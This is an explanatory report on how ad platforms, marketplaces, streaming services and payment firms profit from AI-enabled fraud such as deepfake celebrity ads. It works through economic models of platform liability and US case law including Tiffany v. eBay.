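# When intermediaries profit from AI-enabled fraud and whether they will police it

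## How intermediaries earn from AI-enabled fraud

An intermediary is a firm that hosts, advertises, distributes or takes payment for what others sell. Examples include Amazon's marketplace, Facebook, Spotify and the Visa card network. Intermediaries take a share of each sale or charge for the attention that leads to it, and they generally collect this money whether or not the seller told the truth. Fraudulent sellers used these services long before generative AI, which produces text, images, sound and video on request. But AI has made convincing falsehoods much cheaper to produce. A seller can now offer a medical handbook by a doctor who does not exist, or advertise a pill with a fake video of a real celebrity praising it.

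Deceptive synthetic products are goods that someone makes or promotes with AI and sells with false claims about what they are, who made them or who endorses them. Selling AI-made work is not fraud if the seller describes it honestly, and neither is using an AI-made picture to sell a coat that exists and looks like the picture.

Regulators have begun to ask whether intermediaries gain too much from fraud to police it properly. In September 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sought comment on whether its rule against impersonation should cover platforms that promote impersonators' adverts. Its notice described platforms that "profit from optimizing online ads for third parties" whether or not those parties are legitimate, according to MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026). Law360's *FTC Eyes Tech Cos.' Profits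 In Fight Against Online Scam Ads* is blunter, saying that technology companies "internalize the revenue but externalize the risk." How fair that criticism is depends on the point in a sale at which each firm is paid, and on who bears the loss when the buyer discovers the fraud.

### One sale, from the video to the card payment

The investor Mark Cuban has accused Facebook of running deepfake adverts that used his likeness in diabetes scams, as da Costa reported in *Mark Cuban Accuses Facebook of Running AI Deepfake Scams*. The journalist Maria Shriver has had the same trouble with a video selling an Alzheimer's supplement, according to CaraComp's *What Are Deepfakes* (2026), an article from a company that sells face recognition. Suppose a seller uses a video like these to offer a $60 bottle of pills and never intends to ship it. (The sums below are illustrative unless they come from a named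 source.)

The seller first makes a deepfake video. *Explaining deepfake* (Rijo, 2026) defines a deepfake as AI-made audio, image or video that shows a real person doing or saying something they never did, convincingly enough to pass as authentic. The firm behind the AI tool may collect a subscription fee, which is trivial for the seller when spread over many sales.

When someone opens Facebook or Instagram, Meta, which owns both, runs an instant auction to decide which advert that person sees. The Keyword's *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram* lists three inputs: the advertiser's bid, the likelihood that the user will engage, and the advert's quality and relevance. Roughly, the system multiplies the bid by the estimated chance of a response and adjusts for quality, so the highest bidder does not always win. Jon Loomer's Pubcast (2025) explains that otherwise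 advertisers with terrible adverts and the most money would dominate. Meta bids on the advertiser's behalf, and only as much as it needs to win.

These rules screen out dull adverts better than dishonest ones. An attractive fake draws clicks, and viewers have no reason to complain until they discover the deception. The fraudulent seller can also outbid honest firms. An honest firm that spends $35 making and shipping its own $60 bottle can afford at most $25 of advertising per sale, while a seller who ships nothing can afford nearly $60. If their adverts are equally persuasive, the fraudulent seller wins and pays about $25 per sale, just enough to beat the honest bid.

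That $25 is neither the platform's whole gain from the fraud nor the amount it would lose by banning the seller. Without the fraudulent bid, the honest firm would win the space and pay whatever it took to beat the next advertiser, perhaps $20, so the ban would cost the platform $5. Large totals, such as the $16 billion a year that Meta's internal documents associated with adverts for scams and banned goods, likewise may not show what a platform gains from such adverts or would lose by removing them.

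Advertisers can also pay by result. Google's *About the Display Network ad auction* explains that an advertiser who chooses to pay for conversions pays only for those delivered, and Meta offers a similar arrangement. A conversion is whatever act the advertiser decides to count, often a purchase. If a fraudulent advertiser counts purchases, the platform earns its fee when a victim buys.

The delivery system also identifies who responds to an ad and looks for similar people, which is what the FTC's notice calls "optimizing." In *Fake gifts, real losses as AI ads proliferate* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP published by Tuoi Tre News, the digital media expert Christina Inge described sellers running "hundreds of ad variations to find the audience for the fake." Repeated ads also help persuade buyers. One shopper in the report, Tia Evans, spent more than $200 on four heated robes and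 said she took the risk because she had seen the advert so many times.

The advert leads to a shop page. Evans's seller had its own website, which went offline soon after she paid. Web hosts and suppliers of shop software charge such sellers a modest fee, usually monthly, while marketplaces charge their sellers commission. Lefouili and Madio (2022), in *The economics of platform liability*, put Amazon's typical commission at 8 to 15 per cent of the price, with a minimum of 30 cents, plus either $39.99 a month or, for people selling fewer than 40 items a month, 99 cents an item. Some buyers now reach a fraudulent shop without seeing any advert. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026) describes AI assistants accidentally steering shoppers to sites that scammers built with AI.

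The card payment comes last. The seller's bank, or a payment processor working with it, deducts a fee of around 3 per cent from the $60 and shares the fee with the card network and the buyer's bank.

| Who ends up with the $60 | Seller's own website | Marketplace listing |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising platform | $25.00 | $25.00 |
| Marketplace (15% commission) | none | $9.00, out of which it covers card costs |
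| Banks, processor and card network (3%) | $1.80 | a share of the marketplace's $9.00 |
| Seller | $33.20 | $26.00 |

When nothing arrives, the buyer can dispute the charge under the card network's rules. If the dispute succeeds, the buyer's bank reverses the payment and the seller's bank has to recover the $60 from the seller. If the seller has vanished, the seller's bank or processor bears the loss. Payment firms may therefore lose the most on the sale even though they earn the least from it, which gives them a reason to care about who their customers are. Even the prospect of a dispute may have some effect. A blogger who had ordered one of the robes told AFP that she got reliable tracking only after she reported the order to her card company.

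Some marketplaces choose to carry a similar risk. Maggie McGaugh, who makes videos exposing AI-advertised goods, buys mostly through Temu because it refunds customers whose items do not arrive. The advertising platform is less exposed, because card disputes involve the buyer, the banks and the seller, and the platform keeps the $25.

### Music services and the royalty pool

Music streaming works differently, because listeners do not buy individual songs. A typical service sets aside a fixed share of its revenue as a royalty pool and divides it among rights holders in proportion to plays. If a month's pool is *P* and there are *N* plays in total, a rights holder with *n* plays receives *P* × *n*/*N*.

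Artificial streaming means using software to generate plays and collect royalties. If a service divides a pool of *P* dollars among *N* genuine plays, a musician with *n* of those plays earns *P* × *n*/*N*. If a fraudster adds *F* artificial plays, the musician's payment falls to *P* × *n*/(*N* + *F*). For example, with a pool of $1 million and 100 million genuine plays, a musician with 1 million plays earns $10,000. If a fraudster adds 5 million artificial plays, the service still pays out $1 million, but the musician earns about $9,524 and the fraudster collects about $47,600.

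So the money comes from other artists, in amounts too small for most of them to notice. The service does not lose the $47,600, but it has some reason to care about the fraud, since advertisers object to paying for adverts played only to software, and record companies can raise the matter when they renew their licences. The fraudster uses AI to generate thousands of tracks and spreads the plays across them, so that no single track looks suspiciously popular.

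### Mislabelled products, false advertising and impersonation

Deceptive synthetic products fall into three cases, which differ in what is false and in who is likely to object.

**Mislabelled products** are themselves made by AI, but the seller presents them as something else. The standard example is a book written by a language model and sold with the name and biography of an invented expert. The buyer receives a book but is deceived about who wrote it, and therefore about how far to trust it.

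In **false advertising**, AI supplies the pictures, demonstration or endorsement for a product that is ordinary or does not exist. McGaugh's items, for example, arrive smaller and dimmer than advertised, in fabric "like a cheap costume." Another example is the $280 "smart" Christmas tree whose seller's website disappeared after payment. ABC News' *Alert on AI fake influencers selling supplements and cloths* (2026) covers adverts in which invented doctors and wellness influencers promise miracle cures.

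In **impersonation** scams, the seller uses the identity of a real person or company, as in the Cuban and Shriver videos. Truth in Advertising (TINA.org), a US consumer group, described several variants to the FTC in its *FTC Impersonation Scams Rule Comments*, including celebrity scams and companies that steal people's images to sell "dupe" products.

A single advert can combine these. The heated robe adverts used AI-made pictures to sell poor or non-existent goods, and also suggested that H&M stocked them. H&M told AFP that it sold no such robe and that customers had been contacting it to ask for one. Impersonation matters in practice because the impersonated company, unlike an invented doctor, is a second victim with a name to protect and some capacity to complain to Facebook.

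Nobody has a good count of how common this fraud is. AFP cites an October 2026 survey in which 43 per cent of Americans said AI-generated adverts had duped them. CyberSec24's *AI-Generated Fake Stores Target Holiday Shoppers* (2026) reports a survey by the security company Malwarebytes in which 28 per cent of consumers said they had experienced an AI-related shopping scam in the previous year. The surveys asked different questions, and both relied on shoppers knowing whether AI made what they saw. They would miss people who never realised AI was involved and include people who wrongly blamed it for an ordinary bad purchase.

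### Liability, notices and checks

A seller who lies is directly liable for their own wrong. Most disputes about intermediaries concern secondary liability, which is legal responsibility for a wrong committed by someone else. The practical case for it is that the seller may be anonymous, abroad or broke, and pursuing thousands of small sellers one by one costs more than it recovers. Lefouili and Madio draw on gatekeeper liability, an idea the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman set out in 1986, under which the law can place responsibility on a firm that is able to stop misconduct by withholding its support. An advertising platform, for example, can refuse the advert, and a bank can close the account. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, argued in its *APA Comments* to the FTC that firms which supply the means for impersonation scams often act as gatekeepers.

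Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm however careful it was, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Other rules depend on what the firm knew or had reason to know. A 2024 FTC proposal could have applied to a payment processor that knowingly let a scammer collect victims' money, according to ArentFox Schiff's *FTC Seeks Comments on New Impersonation Regulation to Counter Deepfake AI*. The law firm thought it hard to predict when the agency would decide that a company had "reason to know."

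Under rules that base liability on knowledge, a firm that looks for fraud may become liable for what it finds. Lefouili and Madio report this criticism of the EU's older law on online services, which lacked clear protection for hosts that searched voluntarily. Strict rules carry the opposite risk of over-removal, in which a firm takes down honest sellers or lawful material as a precaution.

The hosting exemption is the EU rule that a host is not liable for users' illegal content unless it knows about the content and fails to act. The rule fits well with notice and takedown, where the host removes material after someone reports it. Notice and takedown costs the host little because those harmed have to do the searching, but it does nothing about fraud that nobody reports.

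In advertiser verification, the platform checks who an advertiser is before running its adverts. This makes fraudsters easier to trace and bans harder to evade, but a verified company can still lie about what it sells. In an audit, an outsider tests whether the intermediary's checks work as it claims.

### What AI changes

The most obvious change is that fraudulent adverts cost less to make. They used to need a film crew, or at least stolen footage that somebody might recognise. Experts told AFP that AI has lowered the cost of a convincing product demonstration, and Malwarebytes reports that criminals can build realistic shops and marketing material faster and on a larger scale.

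A fraudulent listing that takes an afternoon to prepare has to make enough money to justify the time, but a seller who can produce one in a minute can post hundreds and profit from the few that go undetected. This strains notice and takedown in particular, because a person still needs time to write each report, while the seller can replace a removed listing in almost no time.

AI also makes bans less effective. A ban removes the seller's account, along with its pictures, descriptions and brand name, but AI can produce replacements different enough to evade automatic matching. AI is less help in replacing a bank account in a real name or a long record of satisfied customers, so checks on identity and payment should hold up better than checks on content. This is an inference from how hard each is to fake, not a measured effect. Even if those checks work, fraud blocked on one platform may move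 to another platform, country or account. Intermediaries can also use AI to screen listings and adverts, but having the tools doesn't mean a firm will want to pay for the screening.

### Counterfeit goods as a comparison

Counterfeiting is the closest well-studied parallel to AI-enabled fraud. Much as in that fraud, a third party sells under a false description, the marketplace takes a commission, and the seller is hard to trace. Lefouili and Madio quote the OECD calling e-commerce platforms "ideal storefronts for counterfeits."

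Their analysis separates counterfeits that cheat the buyer from those the buyer wants. If a fake is unsafe or plainly not what the buyer expected, a marketplace that hopes for repeat customers has some reason to screen sellers, though that reason may disappear when purchases are one-off. When a buyer knowingly chooses a cheap imitation of a branded shoe, only the brand owner loses. The marketplace may then protect the brand if the brand brings it many sales, or leave the imitations up if they attract enough extra customers.

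Much of this also applies to impersonation. H&M can search for misuse of its name and demand removal, as a shoe company can. In Lefouili and Madio's account, a brand owner's leverage comes from the large volume of sales it can take away from a platform. A celebrity such as Mark Cuban can complain loudly, but he has no such sales to take away from Facebook.

The comparison with counterfeits is weaker for the other cases. An investigator can buy a suspected counterfeit and compare it with the original, but a handbook by an invented dietitian has no original. No brand owner employs people to look for it, and the real dietitians who lose sales to it have no obvious right to demand its removal. Removing items when someone complains may therefore be less effective against AI-made books than research on counterfeits suggests.

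Buyers are also a weaker check. Lefouili and Madio note that reviews can expose bad products, but that some buyers ignore them and some reviews are fake. Reviews also work only if the reviewer has noticed the problem. A buyer whose robe never arrives knows within weeks, but one who takes a useless memory supplement may never be sure whether it worked. A reader of the invented dietitian's book may give it a middling review without realizing that the author doesn't exist.

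## Economic models of when a platform removes fraudulent sellers

A platform that could remove a dishonest seller may earn more by leaving the seller alone. Kraakman, the legal scholar behind the idea of gatekeeper liability, set out in *Gatekeepers* (1986) when the law should try to change that calculation. He took punishing the wrongdoer directly as the normal approach, and thought it worth turning to a third party only under four conditions:

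- Realistic penalties do not deter the wrongdoers themselves.
- The third party has too little reason of its own to step in.
- It can stop the misconduct reliably, whatever other options the wrongdoers have.
- Legal rules can get it to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

Fraudulent sellers who work from abroad under false names are hard to punish, and an advertising platform that keeps its $25 whatever happens has little reason to intervene. It is less clear that a platform can stop these sellers reliably and cheaply, because they can easily move elsewhere and use AI to disguise the fraud.

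A 2003 article by William Landes and Douglas Lichtman weighed the costs of holding a company liable for its customers' copyright infringement. Their example, as Lefouili and Madio describe it, was a manufacturer of decoder boxes that some customers used to infringe. Suing the manufacturer is much cheaper than suing every customer, and the case for doing so grows with the harm and with the saving in legal costs. Jeon, Lefouili and Madio (2021), in *Platform Liability and Innovation*, mention the cost of redesigning the product and the benefit people get from using it lawfully as considerations against liability. Most activity on a marketplace is lawful, so the case for making a platform liable depends largely on how much honest trade it would give up to avoid paying for fraud.

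### A platform that can check its sellers

*Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) models a platform with two kinds of seller, safe and harmful. Sellers know which kind they are, but the platform does not. Harmful sellers gain more from each sale than safe ones, but the harm they cause exceeds their gain. The platform charges sellers a fee per sale and lets users join free. It can also pay for checks that catch some harmful sellers. Each improvement in the checks costs more than the last, and catching every harmful seller would be impossibly expensive. In the basic version, the checks never block a safe seller.

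The $60 bottle of pills can illustrate this. Before paying for advertising, the honest firm gains $25 a bottle and the fraudster $60. Suppose the fraud costs its victim $100, made up of the $60 payment and $40 of further harm, such as wasted time and missed treatment. Nobody can sue the fraudster. Let *m* be the share of sellers who are fraudsters, *e* the proportion of them that the platform catches, *f* its fee, *w* the amount it must pay each victim and *c*(*e*) the cost of the checks. If each seller makes one sale, the platform's profit per seller is

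(1 − *m*)*f* + *m*(1 − *e*)(*f* − *w*) − *c*(*e*)

The platform sets the fee at $25, the most an honest seller will pay. If it owes victims nothing, it earns $25 from each fraudulent sale, and checking sellers would cost money and reduce that income. Hua and Spier show that such a platform does no checking.

Raising the fee would not help unless fraudsters expected to pay enough in damages themselves, because honest sellers would otherwise leave first. If fraudsters expected to pay $40 a sale in damages, they would gain only $20 before the fee, so a $25 fee would drive them away while honest sellers stayed. The platform could cut its fee to $20 to keep them, but if they are a tenth of its sellers, it earns more by keeping the fee at $25. Making the platform liable is therefore unnecessary when victims can recover enough from the sellers.

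When they cannot, some liability helps, but Hua and Spier find that the best amount may be less than the full harm. A platform that earns $25 on a fraudulent sale and owes $100 for it loses $75, so it will spend up to $75 to prevent one. By their accounting, the fraud costs society only $40, since the victim loses $100 and the other parties gain $60. Liability of $65 would reduce the platform's loss to $40, and it would then spend the right amount on checks.

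This result depends on counting the $35 that the fraudster keeps after paying the fee as a benefit to society. Without it, each fraud costs society $75, the same amount the platform loses under full liability. The argument for partial liability is therefore more persuasive when applied to careless sellers of real goods than to people who never meant to deliver anything.

So far the model fits advertising best, since users see whatever adverts the platform runs. On a marketplace, buyers can refuse to buy. If they know that some sellers are dishonest, they will pay less, which reduces the fees sellers can afford and gives the platform its own reason to check sellers. With the same numbers, the best liability falls from $65 to $30 if buyers take half of the expected harm into account, and to zero if they take 65 per cent into account.

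Those lower figures assume that buyers can see how carefully the platform checks sellers. If they can't, the platform can cut back on checks without losing sales. Suppose buyers understand the average risk perfectly but can't observe the checks, and 5 per cent of the sellers who remain under the best level of checking are fraudulent. The best liability is then about $63. Buyers rarely know much about a marketplace's fraud controls, so this is probably the more realistic case.

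### Copies that buyers want

Jeon and colleagues study sellers who infringe intellectual property. In their model, innovators pay to develop products, and each product attracts one imitator. Some imitations are lawful, and the platform must leave them up. Others infringe, and the platform can pay for screening that finds and removes a proportion of them. The platform takes a percentage commission from every seller. Buyers know which product is the copy and benefit from the competition.

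Removing a copy can increase the platform's commission, because the innovator no longer has to compete on price. In one of the paper's numerical examples, an innovator alone earns 2 per buyer, while an innovator and an imitator in competition earn 0.9 each. With a 50% commission, removing the copy raises the platform's income per buyer from 0.9 to 1. The example holds the number of buyers fixed, but in the general model less competition keeps some buyers away. With these figures, losing more than a tenth of them would leave the platform with less income than before.

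The liability rule in the model requires the platform to screen more than it would choose to and to remove any infringing copies it finds. Innovators earn more and develop more products if few buyers leave as a result, but innovation can fall if many leave, because each innovator then sells to a smaller market. When innovation falls, innovators, imitators, buyers and the platform all end up worse off. The platform may also respond to the rule by raising or lowering its commission.

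This argument for leniency mostly fails when the seller deceives the buyer, because the buyer gets no benefit from a heated robe that never arrives. AI-written books fall in between. A reader who doesn't notice that the dietitian is invented may keep using the marketplace, but real dietitians have less reason to write.

Jeon and colleagues also use the model to suggest why famous brands may get little help from platforms. They consider brands that sell only through their own shops while imitators sell on the marketplace. Under fairly mild assumptions, the platform has less incentive to remove the copies when the brand's customers are more loyal, because a strong brand will keep launching products anyway while the platform earns commission on the imitations. Jeon and colleagues connect this result to the shoemaker Louboutin, which sued Amazon over adverts for copies of its red-soled shoes.

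### The threshold for removing a suspicious listing

Platforms often have to decide about a listing that looks suspicious but may be honest. Suppose it is fraudulent with probability *p*. The platform earns a fee of $10 per sale. If the sale is a fraud, the platform loses $4 in reputation and pays a share *s* of the buyer's $100 loss. (These sums are illustrative too.) Its average profit from each sale is

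10 − *p*(4 + 100*s*)

It therefore removes the listing when *p* exceeds 10/(4 + 100*s*).

The best threshold for society is different from the platform's. Suppose an honest sale is worth $30 to the buyer, seller and platform combined, and a fraud costs society $100, without subtracting what anyone earns from it. Keeping the listing then benefits society as long as 30(1 − *p*) is greater than 100*p*, or *p* is below 30/130, about 0.23.

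| Platform's share of the buyer's loss | Removes a listing when the chance of fraud exceeds | Listing with a 15% chance | Listing with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never removes | keeps | keeps |
| 0.1 | 71% | keeps | keeps |
| 0.39 | 23% | keeps | removes |
| 1 | 9.6% | removes | removes |

With no liability, the platform would keep a listing even if it were certain of fraud, because the $10 fee exceeds the $4 loss of reputation. With a liability share of 0.1, it would remove only the most obvious frauds. Meta's internal documents describe a threshold of 95 per cent certainty for a ban, which would correspond here to a share of about 0.07.

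Full liability causes the opposite problem, over-removal. If a listing has a 15 per cent chance of fraud, 100 such sales would include 85 honest ones worth $2,550 and 15 frauds costing $1,500, for a net gain to society of $1,050. The platform would collect $1,000 in fees but lose $1,560 in compensation and reputation, so it removes the listing. It does so because it bears the whole of the buyer's loss but receives only a third of the value of an honest sale. Making the platform liable for about 39 per cent of the buyer's loss would match its removal threshold to the best one for society.

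The risk of over-removal depends on how much of the value of honest trade the platform collects. If its fee were the full $30, even full liability would lead it to remove only listings with a probability of fraud above 30/104, or 0.29, which is slightly too few. Hua and Spier find something similar when they allow for checks that block safe sellers by mistake. The best level of platform liability then stays the same or goes up, because their platform collects the safe sellers' entire gain and so bears the full loss from blocking them. Amazon collects only a commission, so it loses less when it removes an honest seller. Over-removal is therefore likely to be a bigger problem on marketplaces than in advertising auctions, where honest firms may bid away most of their margin.

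### What moves the threshold

A platform that cares more about its reputation needs less liability. If each fraud cost it $24 in lost future business, it would remove listings with more than a 42 per cent chance of fraud even without liability, and the best share of the buyer's loss for it to bear would fall from 0.39 to 0.19. Lefouili and Madio give the example of the fashion site Zalando, which reassures buyers by accepting returns for 100 days when EU law requires 14. Where buyers rarely notice the fraud, as with the useless memory supplement, the platform may lose even less than $4 in future business per fraud.

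Competition makes a platform's reputation matter more if unhappy users can leave. Lefouili and Madio doubt that the threat of leaving is always credible, because users of a social network may have to persuade their friends to move too. Hua and Spier find that competing platforms check sellers more carefully when users can see the platforms' efforts, so the best level of liability may be lower than for a monopoly. If users see the platforms as almost interchangeable, the platforms may even check too much and use up their profits trying to appear safest.

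A commission gives the platform a reason to keep every seller who makes sales, whereas a non-refundable application fee can discourage fraudsters, because they pay it before they know whether the checks will catch them. Suppose the platform in the pill example charged $25 to apply and no commission. A fraudster who would make $60 if admitted would apply only if the chance of admission exceeded 25/60, or about 42 per cent. The platform would have to catch more than about 58 per cent of fraudsters to deter them all. Application fees may be more useful now that AI has made listings almost free to produce. However, Hua and Spier show that a platform with no liability would still prefer to admit the fraudsters and collect a commission from them.

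A penalty bid is a surcharge that an advertising platform imposes on advertisers it suspects of fraud but has not banned. It can weaken the platform's incentive to remove them. Hua and Spier rule out extra charges for harmful sellers in their model, noting that these would make the platform keener to keep such sellers. In the threshold example, doubling the fee for suspects to $20 raises the removal threshold from 23 to 46 per cent when the platform's share of the loss is 0.39. The surcharge may still reduce fraud by making adverts less affordable for suspects, so fraud could rise or fall overall.

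When a platform removes a suspect from an advertising auction, the next bidder makes up part of the lost income. If the removal costs the platform $5 instead of the full $10 fee, the threshold falls by half.

Poor detection makes over-removal worse. If 10 per cent of new sellers are fraudulent and the platform cannot tell which, each new seller has a 10 per cent chance of being a fraudster. This is just above the 9.6 per cent threshold under full liability, so the platform shuts out all new sellers, losing nine honest ones for each fraudster. With perfect detection there would be no over-removal, and bearing any share of the loss above 0.06 would be enough to make the platform remove the fraudsters. Poor detection mainly hurts new sellers because they have no record of satisfied customers to distinguish them.

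Victims who cannot sue a poor or distant seller may also fail to recover money from the platform. If only one victim in ten notices the fraud and makes a successful claim, full liability costs the platform an average of $10 per fraud, and the removal threshold is 71 per cent. A rule that looks far too harsh in the table could therefore be too lenient in practice. Hua and Spier find that higher platform liability can be justified when legal costs discourage valid claims, although the lawsuits may cost more than the benefits they bring.

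### Strict liability or a duty of care

The calculations so far assume strict liability. The alternative is a duty of care, a form of negligence rule. In the threshold example, a court could order the platform to pay the full $100 only for listings it kept despite a chance of fraud above 23 per cent. The platform would keep listings below that level, because it would owe nothing for them, and remove those above it, because keeping them would lose money. This avoids over-removal without requiring lawmakers to find the right share of the loss.

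But the court has to know where the line should be and how suspicious the listing looked at the time. If it set the line at 60 per cent, the platform would keep everything below that. Judges would also know by then that the listing was fraudulent, which can make the warning signs seem more obvious than they were. Lefouili and Madio point out that the victim has to prove the defendant was careless. A shopper who cannot see how a platform screens its sellers will struggle to do that.

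Jeon and colleagues compare a duty to screen with strict liability for infringing copies. In their numerical examples, a duty to screen tends to do better when innovators can rarely prove that a copy harmed them, and strict liability does relatively better as the chance of proof rises from 5 to 15 per cent. Strict liability also gives the platform a reason to raise its commission, because innovators then keep less of each sale and the platform owes them less for lost profits. These results come from graphs for particular values, so they show possible outcomes but not how common those outcomes are.

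How easily buyers can prove harm from fraud depends on the product. Someone whose robe never arrived can easily prove the loss, which favours strict liability. Harm from a book by an invented expert is much harder to prove, so a duty to check authors' identities might achieve more than a right to compensation that hardly anyone uses.

### The argument over immunity

In *Foundations for Platform Liability* (2025), Spier and Van Loo use this research to challenge US platforms' broad immunity. They argue that judges and lawmakers granted it based on untested economic assumptions, including that platforms would police themselves to keep their users and that liability would stifle a young industry.

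Spier and Van Loo's argument is most convincing for people outside the transaction. A deepfake of Mark Cuban harms him whether or not he uses Facebook, so he cannot protect himself by closing his account. They compare such harm to pollution, which a factory has little financial reason to prevent when the damage falls on its neighbours. Platforms have more reason to protect their own users, but users often know little about the risks, and many give too much weight to what they want now.

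The case for relying on the market comes largely from a 2010 article by the law professors Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, which Amazon has cited in court. They argued that buyers will pay more for safer products, so manufacturers already have good reason to make them, and that lawsuits add large costs for little extra safety. Spier and Van Loo reply that this may be true of familiar products with well-informed buyers and an active safety regulator. Online platforms have no regulator as strong, and much of the harm falls on people who never bought anything.

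Spier and Van Loo also think that platforms can now do much more than they could when Congress granted the immunity in 1996. They cite Amazon's claim that its largely automated system stops bad actors before they list a product, and Facebook's removal of more than a billion accounts a year. These examples show that platforms can act on a huge scale, but they are little evidence of how often platforms act correctly, which is what matters for over-removal. Spier and Van Loo accept that where detection is particularly difficult, a platform might be liable only after someone has notified it.

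One proposal is for courts to consider what a platform was technically and financially able to do, rather than what checks it had made in the past, because judging platforms on their past checks would give them a reason not to look for fraud.

Liability could also make it harder for new platforms to compete. If a screening system costs $5 million a year, a marketplace with 100 million annual sales pays five cents a sale, while one with a million pays $5. Lefouili and Madio warn that very strict rules could drive small platforms out of business and encourage large ones to sell more goods themselves, since they can inspect their own stock. Marketplaces might also pass the cost on through higher membership fees, which would put off some sellers and in turn some buyers. Exempting small platforms would reduce these problems, but fraudsters could then move to the exempt platforms.

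The evidence on how liability affects innovation is mixed and comes mostly from medicine. Jeon and colleagues cite the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, who found that greater liability risk around medical implants reduced innovation further along the supply chain. But Galasso and Luo also found that laws reducing doctors' liability tended to reduce patenting of medical instruments. Doctors who fear lawsuits want safer equipment, which gives manufacturers a reason to invent it. Platform liability might similarly create demand for better fraud detection while discouraging new marketplaces.

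Spier and Van Loo conclude that the risk of discouraging useful business should affect the size of the damages and the choice between strict liability and a duty of care, but should not rule out liability altogether. The threshold example also supports some liability, because complete immunity lets the platform profit from frauds it knows about, while making it bear a moderate share of the loss removes many of those frauds and little honest trade. The example does not support full strict liability, at least for a platform that collects only a small part of what honest sales are worth.

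### What the models cannot show

These models do not establish the right level of liability for Amazon or Facebook. The best share of 0.39 depends on invented amounts, and doubling the fee alone would raise it to 0.83. The real amounts are mostly in company records. The platform also partly controls the estimated probability of fraud, because its own software produces the estimate and it will find fewer sellers suspicious if it investigates less.

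The models also simplify how fraudsters respond. Hua and Spier's main model takes the share of harmful sellers as given, although AI may increase it and strict enforcement may reduce it. Jeon and colleagues consider the case where a new imitator replaces each one the platform removes, and find that their main results still hold. But repeated attempts favour persistent sellers. If a platform has an 80 per cent chance of catching each new fraudulent listing, it has only about a 33 per cent chance of catching five in a row. A seller using AI could make those five attempts in an afternoon. Neither paper models fraudsters who leave for another platform, so a measure that works well in the model might only move the fraud there.

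A model also cannot establish that companies respond to liability as predicted. The evidence is thin even for ordinary product liability, which has a much longer history. Spier and Van Loo cite a well-known study of many industries by the law professor George Priest, which found no connection between the growth in product liability lawsuits and accident rates. They also cite a warning from Daniel Kessler and Daniel Rubinfeld that such research is at best "suggestive", because safety regulation and other influences on accidents may have changed at the same time.

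## United States law: when an intermediary answers for someone else's fraud

In the United States, whether a platform is liable for a customer's wrongdoing depends on which law the customer broke. Courts must settle that question first, so they can rarely just assign the platform a share of the buyer's loss, such as 39 per cent, as an economist can. A marketplace can be liable for counterfeit jewellery once it knows which listing is fake. Since March 2026, equally specific knowledge of customers' copyright infringement has not been enough to make a company liable for it. In ordinary fraud cases, courts often dismiss the claim under Section 230, a 1996 statute, before examining what the platform knew.

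### Counterfeit Tiffany jewellery on eBay

The trademark rule comes from *Inwood Laboratories v. Ives Laboratories*, a 1982 Supreme Court case about pills. Ives accused rival drug makers of inducing pharmacists to pass off the rivals' drug as its own. The Court described two situations in which a manufacturer or distributor is responsible for someone else's trademark infringement:

- It intentionally induces the infringement.
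- It continues to supply its product to someone "whom it knows or has reason to know" is infringing.

Lower courts later applied the Inwood test to service providers, including flea markets that rented stalls to sellers of fake T-shirts. In *Tiffany (NJ) Inc. v. eBay Inc.* (2010), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, apparently became the first US appeals court to consider how the test applies to an online marketplace.

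Tiffany sold its new jewellery only through its own outlets, but people were free to resell genuine pieces on eBay. To find out how many of the listings were fake, Tiffany made test purchases in 2004 and 2005, and judged 73.1 per cent of the first batch and 75.5 per cent of the second to be counterfeit. The trial judge, Richard Sullivan, called the exercise "methodologically flawed" and thought it poor evidence of the overall rate. He still found that a significant portion of the "Tiffany" silver on eBay was counterfeit, and that eBay knew some of it might be, but also that a substantial number of the pieces were genuine.

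eBay earned money from both kinds. It charged a listing fee and a commission of 5.25 to 10 per cent, and its subsidiary PayPal took a further 1.9 to 2.9 per cent plus 30 cents. On a $100 pendant, the commission and the PayPal fee would have come to between about $7 and $13. An eBay manager estimated that jewellery and watch listings with "Tiffany" in the title brought in $4.1 million between April 2000 and June 2004. If three-quarters of that came from fakes, which no court found, counterfeits earned eBay roughly $700,000 a year.

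eBay spent up to $20 million a year on trust and safety across the whole site, and more than 200 employees worked only on infringement. Its "fraud engine" automatically searched listings for fake Tiffany goods using about 90 keywords, and eBay suspended hundreds of thousands of sellers a year for all kinds of violations. It also ran a notice and takedown system for brand owners, and removed reported listings within 24 hours, most of them within 12. It refunded its fees when it cancelled a sale, and Judge Sullivan found that it never refused to remove a listing that Tiffany reported.

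But Sullivan also found that eBay had encouraged sellers to take advantage of the demand for Tiffany products and had bought search adverts for "Tiffany" items. After Tiffany complained in 2003, eBay said it had stopped buying the adverts, but Sullivan found that it had continued through a third party.

Tiffany argued that eBay had to act because it knew it had a serious counterfeiting problem. The appeals court disagreed, holding that a marketplace is liable under the Inwood test only if it has some knowledge of "which particular listings are infringing or will infringe in the future." The judges relied partly on the test's wording, which refers to supplying "one whom" the supplier knows to be infringing. They also relied on the Supreme Court's 1984 ruling on Sony's video recorders, which described the Inwood test as concerned with "identified individuals." Tiffany's letters and test purchases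 showed that fakes were common but did not identify the sellers then offering them. eBay removed the listings that Tiffany did identify.

The judges were less sympathetic to eBay over its own adverts, because eBay had chosen the words. They sent the false advertising claim back to Sullivan, who again ruled for eBay later that year. The Supreme Court declined to hear the trademark dispute, which left eBay with no duty to prevent counterfeit sales until someone alerted it to a specific one (Satterthwaite, 2010, *Analyzing the U.S. Supreme Court's Decision Not to Review Tiffany v. eBay*).

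### What a marketplace gains by looking

Suppose a marketplace carries 1,000 listings for a brand's pendants and 700 are fake. The brand reports 200 of the fakes and the marketplace removes them, leaving 800 listings, of which 500 are fake. Even if the marketplace knows that most of the remaining listings are fake, it may owe the brand nothing, because it doesn't know which ones they are. If its staff investigate and identify another 300 fakes, it has to remove those too and give up the fees from them.

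The rule therefore rewards intermediaries much more for responding quickly to complaints than for looking for counterfeits themselves. The fashion designers' association that supported Tiffany objected that its members would have to police eBay and similar sites around the clock, which most could not afford.

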